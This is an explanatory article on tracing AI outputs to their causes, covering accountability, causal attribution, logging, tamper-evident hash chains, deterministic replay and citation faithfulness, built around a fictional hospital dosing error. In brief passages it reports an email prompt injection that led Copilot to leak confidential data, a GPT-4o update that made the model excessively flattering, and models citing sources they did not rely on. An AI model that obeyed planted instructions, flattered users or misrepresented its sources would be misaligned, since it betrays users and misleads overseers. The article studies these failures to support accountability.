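# Tracing and Correcting AI Outputs: What Can Be Traced, and Whether It Makes Accountability Possible

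## What does it mean to trace an AI output to its causes?

Tracing an AI output means finding what produced it, using evidence that other people can check. People usually want this after an answer has turned out to be false or harmful, and they usually also want the answer corrected and someone to take responsibility for the mistake. The systems involved are mostly large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the agents that companies build on them, which use a language model to operate other software.

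Suppose a hospital pharmacist asks such an assistant for the maximum daily dose of a medicine, and the assistant replies 40 mg. That was the right figure until four years ago, when the regulator halved it to 20 mg. The hospital's document store still holds the old leaflet, and the assistant's search function picked it up and passed it to the model along with the question. The old figure also stands on a great many web pages from before the change, and the model learnt from those too. (The case and all its numbers are fictional.)

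### How the wrong dose came about

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, the developer's software runs enormous amounts of text through the model and adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Further rounds, using sample answers and ratings of answers, train it to behave more like a helpful assistant. After that, the weights stay fixed while the model answers questions. The weights aren't labelled with the text that shaped them, so if three thousand old web pages made "40" more likely to follow the name of the medicine, no weight is tagged with the addresses of those pages.

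When the pharmacist types the question, the assistant's software assembles the context, which is all the text the model gets for this response. Here the context contains the hospital's standing instructions (answer briefly, give a figure), the question, and the old leaflet. The model turns that text into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks one token, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text, and runs the model again to get the next. The reply "40 mg" is the result of a few such draws. Because the draws are random, the same context can produce 40 mg one time and 20 mg another. So a cause of the answer usually made it more likely but seldom guaranteed it.

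There are four places where a cause of the wrong dose can lie:

- the context, with its old leaflet and its instruction to give a figure;
- the training data, with its old web pages;
- the internal computation, meaning whatever operations inside the model let 40 win over 20;
- the decisions of people, both at the developer, which chose the training data, and at the deployer (here the hospital), which never cleared out its document store.

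These four causes work together, so it would be a mistake to blame only one. The leaflet could affect the answer only through the computation, and it was in the context only because somebody had built a search that ignores dates. The causes can also change over time. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026), a preprint about how companies release AI software, lists what the behaviour of such a system depends on: the source code, the model version, the instructions, the retrieval settings, the definitions of the tools, the runtime settings and the environment. Most of these can change while the source code stays the same. For example, a hospital that switches to a new model version overnight has a different assistant the next day, even if its source code is unchanged.

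### Records, explanations and answering for a mistake

Engineers used the word traceability long before language models existed. The international standard for software life cycles, as Azarang quotes it, defines it as how far one can establish relationships between things such as a requirement, the part of the system that meets it and the test that verifies it. In *Outlining Traceability* (2021), the computer scientist Joshua Kroll uses a broader definition, which requires establishing how a system worked and also how people created it and for what purpose, so that the records of what it did mechanically connect to the records of how it was made. In the pharmacist's case, a line in a file showing that the old leaflet entered the context at 14:02 would meet only part of this requirement. The records would also have to show who decided that the search should cover withdrawn leaflets, what they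 expected to gain, and whether anyone tested it before the pharmacists used it.

Kroll wants the two halves joined because his goal is accountability, a word people use for almost anything good in an organisation. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, needed a definition narrow enough to check whether the institutions of the European Union were accountable. He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. If the medicines regulator can summon the hospital, question its account and fine it, then the hospital is accountable to the regulator for the dose. If the hospital only posts its files on a website, it is being transparent, which is useful to a forum but does not create one.

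Scholars disagreed about whether the definition should include consequences. Bovens included them, arguing that the possibility of a sanction, even if it is never used, distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. He chose the word "consequences" because it is milder than "sanctions": some effective forums, such as ombudsmen, often cannot punish anyone, and a forum may also approve.

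Tracing supplies part of what the forum needs. The political scientist Johan Olsen, quoted in *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, wrote that accountability "involves establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility", and then applying standards and sanctions. But an inquiry can establish the facts and causes without anyone being held responsible. Kroll (2020), in *Accountability in Computer Systems*, describes the first Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself shortly after launch in 1996, at a direct loss of about $370 million. The inquiry traced the failure to a single routine that tried to convert a number into a format too small to hold it. The routine had no use after lift-off, and engineers had carried the code over from the previous rocket. The tracing is hard to fault, yet no individual and no part of the development team was held directly responsible, because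 programmers, designers, requirements engineers, testers and managers could each have caught the error and each had looked only at their own part. This is usually called the problem of many hands.

The rocket also shows that a record is different from an explanation. A record contains what happened: the question, the leaflet, the settings and the reply. It shows that the leaflet was in the context, but not whether the leaflet changed the reply, because the model might have written 40 mg anyway. An explanation gives the reasons, and it has to leave most things out to be useful. Kroll makes this point about human officials. Nobody asks for an account of a decision in terms of the official's neurons, and such an account would be too complex to mean anything. Institutions instead develop explanations that are "selective and contrastive", telling the right people what they need at a useful level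 of detail. With a language model, the temptation to settle for the record is greater, because the operator can store every number the computer calculated to produce "40 mg". That record would be complete and exact, but it wouldn't help the pharmacist understand why the model wrote 40 mg.

Neither a record nor an explanation settles what Azarang calls justifiability, which is whether the evidence people had at the time entitled them to release the system. The hospital might produce a flawless record and a correct explanation of the 40 mg and still have been unjustified in putting the assistant in the dispensary. "Explain" therefore has two meanings in this field. Engineers explain an output by giving its causes, while an actor in Bovens's sense explains its conduct by giving reasons that have to satisfy somebody.

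Correction is also separate from tracing. Self-correction here means that a system revises its own output because someone has told it the output is wrong or because its own checks have found the error. If the pharmacist types "are you sure?" and the assistant switches to 20 mg, that is intrinsic self-correction, because the assistant received no new information about the dose. If she pastes in the current leaflet, the assistant has external feedback. In both cases the answer is now right, but nobody has learned why it was wrong. The old leaflet is still in the store and the weights are unchanged, so the next pharmacist may well get 40 mg.

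### What makes something a cause

Most methods of tracing rest on an idea that Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces back to David Hume, who in 1748 described a cause as an object such that "if the first object had not been, the second had never existed". The philosopher David Lewis turned this into a formal theory in 1973. In his theory, one event depends causally on another if it happens when the other happens and would not have happened without it. To apply this counterfactual test to the assistant, an investigator would remove the leaflet from the context, ask again, and see whether the answer changes. Because the software draws its tokens at random, one repetition proves little. A careful investigator would ask several hundred times each with and without the leaflet, and compare how often 40 mg comes up.

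Taking the leaflet out is a much better test than counting cases in past conversations. Kroll gives a medical example of how counting can mislead. Researchers trained a model to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, and it rated patients with asthma as safer than the rest. Doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous. The hospital sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra attention kept more of them alive, and the model had learned that they survived more often but not why. Something similar could easily happen in the dispensary. Wrong doses might cluster in the conversations that contained old leaflets, but old leaflets go with old medicines, for which the web is full of outdated figures, so a count could not show whether the leaflets or those figures caused the errors.

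The test also needs a contrast, because "Why did the assistant say 40 mg?" can mean more than one thing. The old leaflet and the old web pages explain why it said 40 mg rather than 20 mg. But if the question is why it said 40 mg rather than suggesting a check of the current formulary, the leaflet hardly matters, and the hospital's instruction to be brief and give a figure matters a good deal. Both answers are true, so an investigator from the company that supplied the leaflets and one from the company that wrote the instructions could each pick the answer that suits them without saying anything false.

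Researchers who study models' internals build the contrast into the measurement. In the procedure Mueller describes, a researcher gives the model the words "The manager", records the gap between its scores for "is" and "are", then alters one component of the network and records how much the gap changes. Anything that raises both scores equally doesn't change the gap, so the measurement misses it. In the dose example, a researcher who measured the gap between "40" and "20" would miss every component whose effect was to make the model state a number when it should have declined to answer.

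Even a good test with a clear contrast may not justify tracing an output back link by link, because each step can depend on the one before without the last depending on the first. Mueller borrows an example in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. His survival depends on his ducking, and his ducking depends on the boulder, but nobody would say that he is alive because of the boulder. The same can happen if the assistant has a safety rule to check the national database whenever a leaflet is more than three years old. An old leaflet triggers the check, the check returns 20 mg, and the assistant gives the right dose. Every step depends on the previous one, but the assistant would also have said 20 mg with a current leaflet, so its correct answer does not depend on the leaflet being old. Mueller expects dependence to break down like this often inside neural networks,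 where thousands of paths run in parallel, except where everything has to pass through one bottleneck. An investigator who has established each step still has to test whether the output depends on the first one.

### Two causes, each enough alone

The counterfactual test is known to fail when several causes are at work and each would have been sufficient. Philosophers call this overdetermination. For example, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, the rocks arrive together, and the bottle breaks. It would have broken without Suzy's rock, and also without Billy's, so by the test neither rock broke it. The pharmacist's case has the same structure, because the leaflet and the training data both point to 40 mg.

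| Old leaflet in the context | Old figure learnt in training | Chance of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.05 |
| yes | no | 0.90 |
| no | yes | 0.90 |
| yes | yes | 0.95 |

The pharmacist's case is the bottom row, where both the leaflet and the old figure in training were present. The simplest way to measure a cause is the leave-one-out test, which removes one possible cause and measures how much the result changes. Removing either the leaflet or the old figure lowers the chance of a wrong dose from 0.95 to 0.90, so each scores 0.05. Together they raised the chance from 0.05 to 0.95, a rise of 0.90, but their scores add up to only 0.10. The hospital can therefore report in good faith that its leaflet made almost no difference, and the developer can report the same about its training data, which leaves the wrong dose mostly unexplained.

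One way round this comes from game theory. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, wanted to divide the proceeds of joint work, for instance a harvest between a landlord who owns the field and the peasants who supply the labour. The landlord's field yields nothing without workers, and the workers have nothing to harvest without the field, so it makes no sense to ask how much of the corn each produced alone. His answer was to imagine the participants arriving one at a time in a random order, to credit each with whatever the total gains on their arrival, and to average over all the orders. In symbols, the Shapley value of participant *i* is

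φ(*i*) = E[ *v*(*P* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*P*) ]

where *P* is the set of those who arrived before *i*, *v* is what a given set achieves, and E is the average over all orders, each equally likely. With the leaflet and the training data as the two participants there are only two orders. If the leaflet comes first, it raises the chance of a wrong answer from 0.05 to 0.90, a gain of 0.85. If it comes second, it raises the chance from 0.90 to 0.95, a gain of 0.05. Its value is therefore

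φ(leaflet) = (0.85 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.45

and the same sum gives 0.45 for the training data. The two shares add up to 0.90, which is the whole of the rise. Shapley reports that no other rule satisfies three postulates at once: participants in identical positions get identical shares, the shares add up to the total, and the shares in two games combined are the sums of the shares in each.

The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of causes. Two causes need only the four rows of the table, but twenty retrieved documents would need more than a million. Worse, two of the four rows require a model that never learnt the old figure, and obtaining one could mean retraining from the start, so work on training data mostly relies on approximations such as influence functions.

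The size of a cause depends on the question asked, even when the method is free of error. Correct arithmetic on the same table gives the leaflet's effect as 0.05, 0.45 or 0.85. The 0.05 is the figure for this pharmacist, who would almost certainly not have been safe without the leaflet. The 0.85 is what the leaflet adds when nothing else is wrong. It should worry another hospital with a cleaner model, because such a leaflet could easily mislead a model that had learnt nothing out of date. The 0.45 is the figure to use for splitting the cost of the error among those responsible.

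The measured effect of removing a cause also depends on what replaces it. The table compares the old leaflet with no leaflet. Suppose that putting the current leaflet in the context would lower the chance of a wrong answer to 0.10, despite what the model learnt in training (another illustrative figure). Then deleting the old leaflet lowers that chance by 0.05, while replacing it lowers the chance by 0.85. A hospital that had run only the deletion test would conclude that its document store was not worth fixing, even though replacing the leaflet would have prevented most of the wrong answers.

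The table also doesn't show how the two causes worked together. The model may have drawn on both at once, like two rocks landing together. Or it may have copied the figure from the leaflet, and would have used what it learnt in training only if the leaflet had been missing. The second arrangement is called preemption, and intuitively it makes the leaflet the real cause and the training data only a backup. The four probabilities could be the same in both cases, so telling them apart takes evidence from inside the model. Problems with preemption led Lewis to revise his theory quite radically, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*. The question is still open. Andreas and Guenther (2022) argue that even sophisticated counterfactual accounts handle overdetermination and preemption only by a strategy that gives wrong results in other cases.

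Both patterns are relevant to real models, but preemption is better documented inside networks. Mueller points to known cases in which one component takes over a job after researchers disable the component that normally does it. As of 2024, he knew of no confirmed example of simultaneous overdetermination among the components of a large language model. He thought that components with the same effect more often add to one another, so that each one's contribution can be detected. His caution concerns the inside of the network. Redundancy in the context arises easily, for example when a document store holds two copies of the same old leaflet.

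The answer also depends on how finely we divide the causes. Suppose the old leaflet reached the model only because the hospital made two decisions, one to keep withdrawn leaflets in the store and one to let the search ignore dates, and that either decision alone would have done no harm. The three participants can now arrive in six orders. In four of them, the training data arrives before both hospital decisions are in place and adds 0.85 to the chance of a wrong dose. In the other two it arrives last and adds 0.05. Its Shapley value is (4 × 0.85 + 2 × 0.05) / 6, or about 0.58, and the two hospital decisions get about 0.16 each. The assistant and the chance of a wrong dose are unchanged, but the hospital's total share has fallen from 0.45 to 0.32 because its part is now described as two decisions instead of one leaflet. Responsibility for Ariane 5 was similarly diluted as it was spread over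 many people.

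## What can logs and replay reconstruct?

To test whether the old leaflet caused the wrong dose, an investigator first has to know that the leaflet was in the context. The best evidence after the event is the log, the record the software makes as it runs. With a good enough log, the investigator can also try a replay, which means running the same model again on the same context.

### What a useful log holds

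Suppose the hospital has since turned its assistant into an agent that can write a dose into a patient's chart. (The example is still fictional.) One morning a chart shows 40 mg, and nobody remembers how the figure got there. To reconstruct what happened, the hospital's log would need to hold:

- the exact version of the model and of the software around it;
- the full context, including the text of the leaflet and not just its file name, since somebody may replace the file later;
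- the sampling settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, and the seed, which is the number that starts the random draws;
- every tool call, with what the agent sent and what came back;
- the person for whom the agent acted, and the credentials it used;
- any human approval, with the person's name, the time and what the screen showed.

Most of these items already have standard names. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for software logs and measurements, has a set of conventions for generative AI. They are built on the span, which is a record of one operation with a start, an end and a list of labelled values. Each span has its own identifier and normally holds the identifier of its parent, the operation that started it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* names the operations,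 and in a later edition OpenTelemetry added one for a whole workflow. The spans behind the chart entry might look like this:

| Span | Parent | Operation | What it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | `invoke_workflow` | the pharmacist's request to prepare a patient's medicines |
| 2 | 1 | `invoke_agent` | the call to the dosing agent |
| 3 | 2 | `retrieval` | the search, which returned the old leaflet |
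| 4 | 2 | `chat` | the context, and the model's reply asking to enter 40 mg |
| 5 | 2 | `execute_tool` | the entry of 40 mg in the chart |

The investigator starts from the chart entry in span 5, follows its parent link to span 2, and from there reaches span 1 and the pharmacist's request. Spans 3 and 4 also have span 2 as their parent, so the investigator finds the leaflet and the reply too. The links show which request each operation belonged to.

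The links break if any program along the way fails to pass on the identifiers. A conversation identifier partly makes up for this by connecting separate requests from the same session. The monitoring company Honeycomb tells its customers to put one on every span in a conversation, while OpenTelemetry requires it only when it is available.

A hospital that recorded only the default fields would not find the leaflet in its log. The instructions, the messages sent to the model and the model's replies are all "opt-in" fields, and OpenTelemetry warns that the messages are likely to contain personal data. It also advises against recording tool definitions by default, because they can be large. So span 4 might hold a temperature of 0.7 and token counts of 3,100 in and 12 out, but none of the text. The agent conventions also have no field for a human approval, so the hospital would have to define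 its own.

The model version poses a similar problem. The conventions have one field for the model the software requested, such as "gpt-4", and another for the model that replied, such as "gpt-4-0613". An investigator needs the second field, but the later edition no longer lists it on the span for calling a remote agent.

The names are still changing. The database vendor Greptime (2026) lists changes to the generative AI conventions in every release from version 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the field that identifies the provider. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved the conventions to their own repository in June 2026, that they still have "Development" status, and that there was no official release as of 21 August. An investigator who compares logs from different suppliers may therefore find the same fact under different names.

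### How a chain of hashes exposes an edit

Even a detailed log is weak evidence if the hospital can quietly edit it. A tamper-evident log makes edits detectable with a hash function H, which turns any input into a number of fixed length. The same input always gives the same number, and with a good hash function nobody can feasibly find a different input that gives that number too. The software stores each record *r*ᵢ together with a hash

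*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *r*ᵢ)

where *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the hash stored with the previous record. Each hash therefore depends on its own record and on all the records before it.

In a toy version small enough to check by hand, H adds its two inputs, squares the sum and keeps the last three digits, and the chain starts at *h*₀ = 100. There are three records, each reduced to one number: the agent retrieved leaflet 12, the model replied 40 mg, and pharmacist 7 approved the entry.

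| Record | Calculation | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|
| *r*₁ = 12 | (100 + 12)² = 12,544 | 544 |
| *r*₂ = 40 | (544 + 40)² = 341,056 | 056 |
| *r*₃ = 7 | (56 + 7)² = 3,969 | 969 |

Suppose someone at the hospital changes the 40 to 20. An auditor who recomputes the second hash gets (544 + 20)² = 318,096, which gives 096, but the stored hash is 056. If the same person also changes the stored hash to 096, the mismatch moves to the third record, where (96 + 7)² = 10,609 gives 609, but the stored hash is 969.

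The culprit can replace that hash too. The rebuilt chain (544, 096, 609) is consistent, and an auditor who has only the hospital's file can't tell it from the original. Catching the culprit now requires a witness, someone outside the hospital who received a hash before the edit. If the regulator noted down 969 that evening, the rebuilt chain won't match it. But the witness's hash has to cover the edited record. A regulator who holds only 544 would notice nothing, because 544 depends only on the first record. So an operator that sends out one hash a day can still rewrite any records made since the last one.

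The chain can't reveal that the software failed to write a record. If the software had recorded the leaflet and then the approval, leaving out the model's reply, the second hash would be (544 + 7)² = 303,601, which gives 601. The chain would pass every check, including a comparison with the witness's copy. It would also protect a false record, such as one that says 20 when the model replied 40.

The toy function is too weak for real use because a reply of 872 mg would give the same hash as one of 40 mg. SHA-256, a common choice, has 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs, and nobody has published two inputs that produce the same one.

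### What investigators need and what is usually missing

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the most detailed list of what an investigation requires. Its approach is borrowed from the study of human error in fields such as aviation, and it sorts the possible causes of an incident into three groups. System factors are built in before use, like the training data, the training methods, the standing instructions and the software around the model. Contextual factors are specific to the occasion, such as an unclear task, a faulty tool or a misleading document. Cognitive errors are visible failures in what the agent noticed, understood, decided or did, and the paper uses the term without claiming that the agent has a human-like mind.

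Ezell and colleagues want investigators to be able to choose among these causes using activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools. Beyond the conversation between the user and the model, they ask for the inputs and outputs of every component, including filters and any second model that checks the first, and a log of what changed with each new model version. They also ask for each tool's state before, during and after the agent used it (the contents of a shopping cart, for instance), and how the agent got access, whether with the user's credentials, the developer's, or an account it created itself.

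Outsiders rarely get any of this. Public incident databases rely on news articles and voluntary reports, and Ezell and colleagues found that they contain none of the three kinds of information. Developers can check their own logs and documentation, but they mostly analyse incidents in private and have little incentive to share what they find. For example, in 2025 researchers reported EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that meant a malicious email with hidden instructions could lead Copilot to disclose confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but the public advisories did not detail how and why the agent complied. Outsiders could not tell whether the model had mistaken the hidden commands for the user's or had recognised that they came from someone else and obeyed anyway, two failures that would probably need different fixes.

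Some facts are missing even from the developer's log. If an agent operates a browser, its activity log consists of screenshots, which may not show that the user agreed to a data policy in an earlier session. Details of the user's settings and installed software may exist only on the user's machine.

### How long logs last

Providers may also delete logs before an investigator asks for them. As of May 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements to store nothing unless the law required it. If a patient falls ill in March and complains in June, a provider that deletes logs after 30 days will no longer have them, and the case will depend on whatever the hospital kept.

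Keeping every log forever would be a poor solution, because a complete log of a dispensary's assistant also records which patients take which medicines. Ezell and colleagues suggest that companies store complete logs for a default period and extend it if an investigation needs more time. The period could be longer from the start where incidents are more likely or more serious, such as when an agent helps with financial decisions or can spend a user's money. Incident reports could contain redacted logs, with only investigators seeing the full version. Ezell and colleagues add that uncertainty about liability and compliance can discourage organisations from reporting incidents in full.

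Deleting records for privacy also conflicts with the hash chain, because an auditor can't recompute a hash from a record that no longer exists. One solution is to hash each record separately, put that hash into the chain instead of the text, and keep the hash when the text is deleted. The auditor can still verify the order and number of the records. The hospital should mix a random number into each record before hashing it, and delete that number along with the text. Otherwise anyone could work out a deleted dose by hashing 10 mg, 20 mg, 40 mg and so on until one matched.

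### Why the same input can give a different output

Even with a complete log, a replay that gives the same model the same context may not reproduce the original answer. One reason is that the software chooses tokens randomly. An investigator can prevent this by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the software always take the token with the highest score, but outputs still vary. Reusing the seed doesn't guarantee a match either. OpenTelemetry says only that requests with the same seed value are "more likely to return same result".

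The variation starts with rounding, because computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, so adding 4 twice leaves 1,000. If you add the two 4s first, you get 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. So the total depends on the order of the additions.

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed that the order varies mainly because servers process requests in batches of different sizes. Many engineers had thought it varied because a graphics processor works on many parts of a sum at once and the parts finish at unpredictable times. That explanation was mostly wrong, since the same matrix multiplication, run a thousand times on a graphics processor, gives identical results down to the last bit. A server groups requests from many users to save time, and the small programs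 that do the arithmetic, called kernels, divide up long sums to suit the size of the batch. The pharmacist's question may therefore go through a different order of additions at a busy hour than at night. The scores then differ slightly, and if two tokens are nearly tied, the model can choose the other one.

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab gave the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most frequent appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 runs were identical for the first 102 tokens. Starting at the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". Since no answer made up more than 7.8% of the runs, two runs picked at random would differ at least 92% of the time, even with the same prompt and settings.

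Both birthplaces are correct, so that difference is harmless, but other differences are not. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on a server running SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, and the answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems (2.5%) changed.

### Making a replay exact

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the kernels for the three operations that involve long sums (normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention) so that the order of additions no longer depends on the batch. The usual method for attention, for example, divides the stored text into a number of pieces that depends on how busy the processor is. The new method fixes the size of the pieces, so 1,000 entries always split into three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With the new kernels, all thousand answers about Feynman were identical.

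The fix made the system slower. On a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, a thousand short requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the first version of the fix. An improvement to the attention kernel cut that to 42 seconds, still about 60% longer than with the standard software.

Later work has tried to get the same guarantee with less overhead. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) built the approach into SGLang. *LLM-42* (2026) instead runs the fast kernels, checks their output, and rolls it back where it finds a mismatch. The overhead is roughly proportional to the share of requests that need to be reproducible, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), so a hospital could use it only for dosing questions. Xin and colleagues also kept the fast kernels, but fixed in advance the few values the server uses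 to choose among them. In their tests, each token took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as with standard settings, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes that SGLang and a similar program, vLLM, already offer.

Xin and colleagues also give a formula that amounts to a checklist for anyone who wants to replay an output:

*y* = F(*x*, *s*; *M*, *D*, *T*; *B*)

The output *y* depends on the prompt *x*, the seed *s*, the model's code and weights *M*, the deployment *D* (the serving software and the type and number of processors), the fixed kernel settings *T*, and the state of the batch *B*, which includes other people's requests. A log can hold all of these except *B*. Recording *B* would mean keeping strangers' conversations to reproduce the pharmacist's, so it is much better to make *y* independent of *B*. *BlockLock* (2026) tries to do this by fixing the batch's shape, and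 reports exact reproduction across three hardware platforms and five models.

A "deterministic" mode can guarantee less than its name suggests. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang by varying the batch, the way the server splits a long prompt, and its reuse of earlier work. On Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four configurations gave identical scores in every comparison. On Gemma 3 4B, all four produced mismatches in every kind of test. A mismatch in the last bits of a score often leaves the text unchanged, so a pharmacist might never see some of these differences. But an investigator couldn't assume that a "deterministic" server would reproduce the original answer. Qin and colleagues also built their own server and proved mathematically, under stated assumptions, that it avoids such mismatches. It passed all 5,488 comparisons, but it is slower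 than both programs' standard modes and SGLang's deterministic mode.

Exact replay would also let outsiders check the log itself, which is one aim of verifiable inference. An auditor with the model's weights could rerun it with the logged context and seed, then compare the result with the logged reply. This would reveal if someone had logged 20 mg when the model had replied 40 mg, which the hash chain could not do. But a forger could run the model again with the current leaflet and log that exchange in place of the real one. The auditor's rerun would then match the log, and only a witness who had already received a hash of the real exchange could reveal the swap. The auditor also needs the provider's cooperation to get the weights of a closed model. Ezell and colleagues propose secure access programmes for investigators in serious cases.

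### What replay adds and what ends it

Replay is mainly useful for changing one thing and running the model again, which turns the counterfactual test into an experiment. The investigator can remove the leaflet, replace it with the current one, or delete the instruction to give a figure, while holding everything else fixed. If the replay is exact, any difference in the output must come from the change. Otherwise, the wording may vary between runs even when nothing has been changed, so the investigator should compare the doses rather than the full texts.

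Even with exact replay, the investigator still needs several hundred runs to measure how much the leaflet raised the risk. If the chance of a wrong dose is 0.95 with the leaflet and 0.90 without it, twenty runs of each give an estimated difference with a standard error of about 0.08, which is larger than the true difference of 0.05. With four hundred runs of each, the standard error falls to about 0.02, which is small enough to detect the effect. Each run needs a different seed, because replaying with the same seed would produce the same answer every time.

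Agents are harder to replay than single answers. As long as the agent makes the same tool calls as before, the investigator can feed it the recorded results. But if the investigator removes the leaflet, the agent may search the national database instead, and the log will have no result for that search. The investigator then has to query the live database, which may have changed since, or make up a plausible result, and in either case the experiment no longer recreates the original conditions.

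Replay becomes impossible when something it depends on disappears. If a provider retires the model version, a customer without the weights can't restore it. Tools change their behaviour, and web pages change or vanish, so Ezell and colleagues recommend linking to archived copies from the time of the incident. Even if the weights are available, new processors or serving software can alter the arithmetic. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* calls exact reproduction a "tractable engineering problem", and the 2026 results support that for a system whose operator has preserved it. The operator has to start preserving it before anyone knows there will be an incident.

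### What a perfect log leaves open

If the hospital's log were complete, accurate, witnessed and permanent, an investigator could establish which model version replied, what text it received, what it wrote, which account changed the chart and who approved the change. Those facts would settle many disputes, such as whether the old leaflet was in the context or whether the pharmacist typed the wrong medicine.

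An investigator can't tell from the log alone whether the leaflet changed the answer, but replaying the model with the leaflet deleted from the context can help. Neither the log nor replay can isolate the influence of the old web pages in the training data, because the investigator can't delete them from the model's weights. Replay also repeats the model's computation without explaining it.

The log records only part of how people made their decisions. If pharmacist 7 approved the dose two seconds after the screen opened, the investigator may suspect she didn't read the screen, but the timestamps can't prove it. The reason the search covered withdrawn leaflets is more likely to be in emails and meeting minutes from months earlier, if anyone wrote it down.

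Full access to one's own system doesn't guarantee finding the cause of a problem either. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The company could examine its training records and the model itself, but as Ezell and colleagues recount, it could conclude only that several changes that had each looked beneficial "may have played a part" when combined.

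## Can an answer be traced to the documents and instructions the model was given?

A hospital with a good log can check whether the old leaflet was in the context, and can replay the request without it to see how much it mattered. Most users have only the citations that the assistant prints beside its answer. Suppose the assistant replies "40 mg [1]" and the citation links to the old leaflet, which does say 40 mg. The pharmacist can't tell from this whether the figure came from the leaflet, because the model also learnt the old figure in training and might have written 40 mg anyway, then attached a document that agreed.

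A source supports a statement if it says the same thing, and the model relied on the source if the source changed what the model wrote. Anyone can check support by reading the source, but checking reliance takes an experiment. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches for documents and puts them in the model's context. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation faithful only if the document was in the context, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it.

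A model can also rely on a source that doesn't support its answer. If a leaflet says that each tablet contains 40 mg and the model wrongly gives 40 mg as the daily limit, a search for supporting documents may find nothing. An investigator would still need to find the leaflet to prevent similar errors, because it caused this one.

### How assistants make citations

The simplest way to get references is to have the model write them from memory, but this doesn't guarantee that they are correct. Wallat and colleagues note that early versions of ChatGPT, which couldn't search, often produced broken links and made-up titles and authors.

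A second way is to attach citations after the model has written its answer, by running a separate search for pages that match it. The pages exist, and a good search will often find ones that support the answer, but the model can't have relied on a page it received only after it finished writing. Some systems give the model documents first and still run a second, independent search for the citations, which has the same weakness.

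The third way is to build citation into retrieval. The software numbers the retrieved documents, puts them in the context, and instructs the model to cite them by number as it answers. If the software also rejects numbers that match no document, it can guarantee that every cited document was in the context. This check doesn't establish whether the document supports the sentence or whether the model relied on it, because the model produces citation numbers the same way it produces the rest of the answer, by predicting the next token.

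### How well citations hold up

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested whether the sources AI assistants cite support their answers. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions about the news to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers and found significant sourcing problems in 31%, such as a cited page that didn't contain the claim, or no source at all. The rate was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity.

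Some of the citations seemed to be there for show. When asked about the name change to the "Gulf of America", Perplexity listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT, including a 2012 article about a mumps outbreak. The Finnish broadcaster Yle called such references "ceremonial citations".

These figures describe products from mid-2025, and every question included a request to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, so rates in ordinary use may differ. In the BBC's own ratings, the share of answers with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% in its earlier study to 37% in this one.

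The journalists could compare an answer with the cited page, but they couldn't see whether the page had influenced the answer. Wallat and colleagues tried to test whether a model relies on the passages it cites. They gave Command R+, a Cohere model trained to answer from documents, real users' questions with five Wikipedia passages for each. They then copied a few words of its answer, such as "Emperor penguin", into a passage it hadn't cited for those words, and ran the model again. The added words don't support the answer, so a model that cites passages for their content should ignore them.

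Command R+ cited the doctored passage in 12% of cases when the passage was chosen at random, and in 57% when it was one the model had rated relevant but not cited. Wallat and colleagues see this as evidence of post-rationalisation, in which the model already has its answer and attaches it to a passage with matching words. The 57% is the share of doctored passages of the second kind that the model cited, not the share of all citations that are unfaithful, though the wording of the paper's abstract makes that misreading more likely.

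They also planted words in passages that the answer already cited for something else, and Command R+ cited 55% of those passages. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) showed in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* that such a figure means little without a control. In their version of the experiment, a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, cited 79% to 90% of these passages. It cited all of them without the planted words, because the researchers had picked passages it was already citing.

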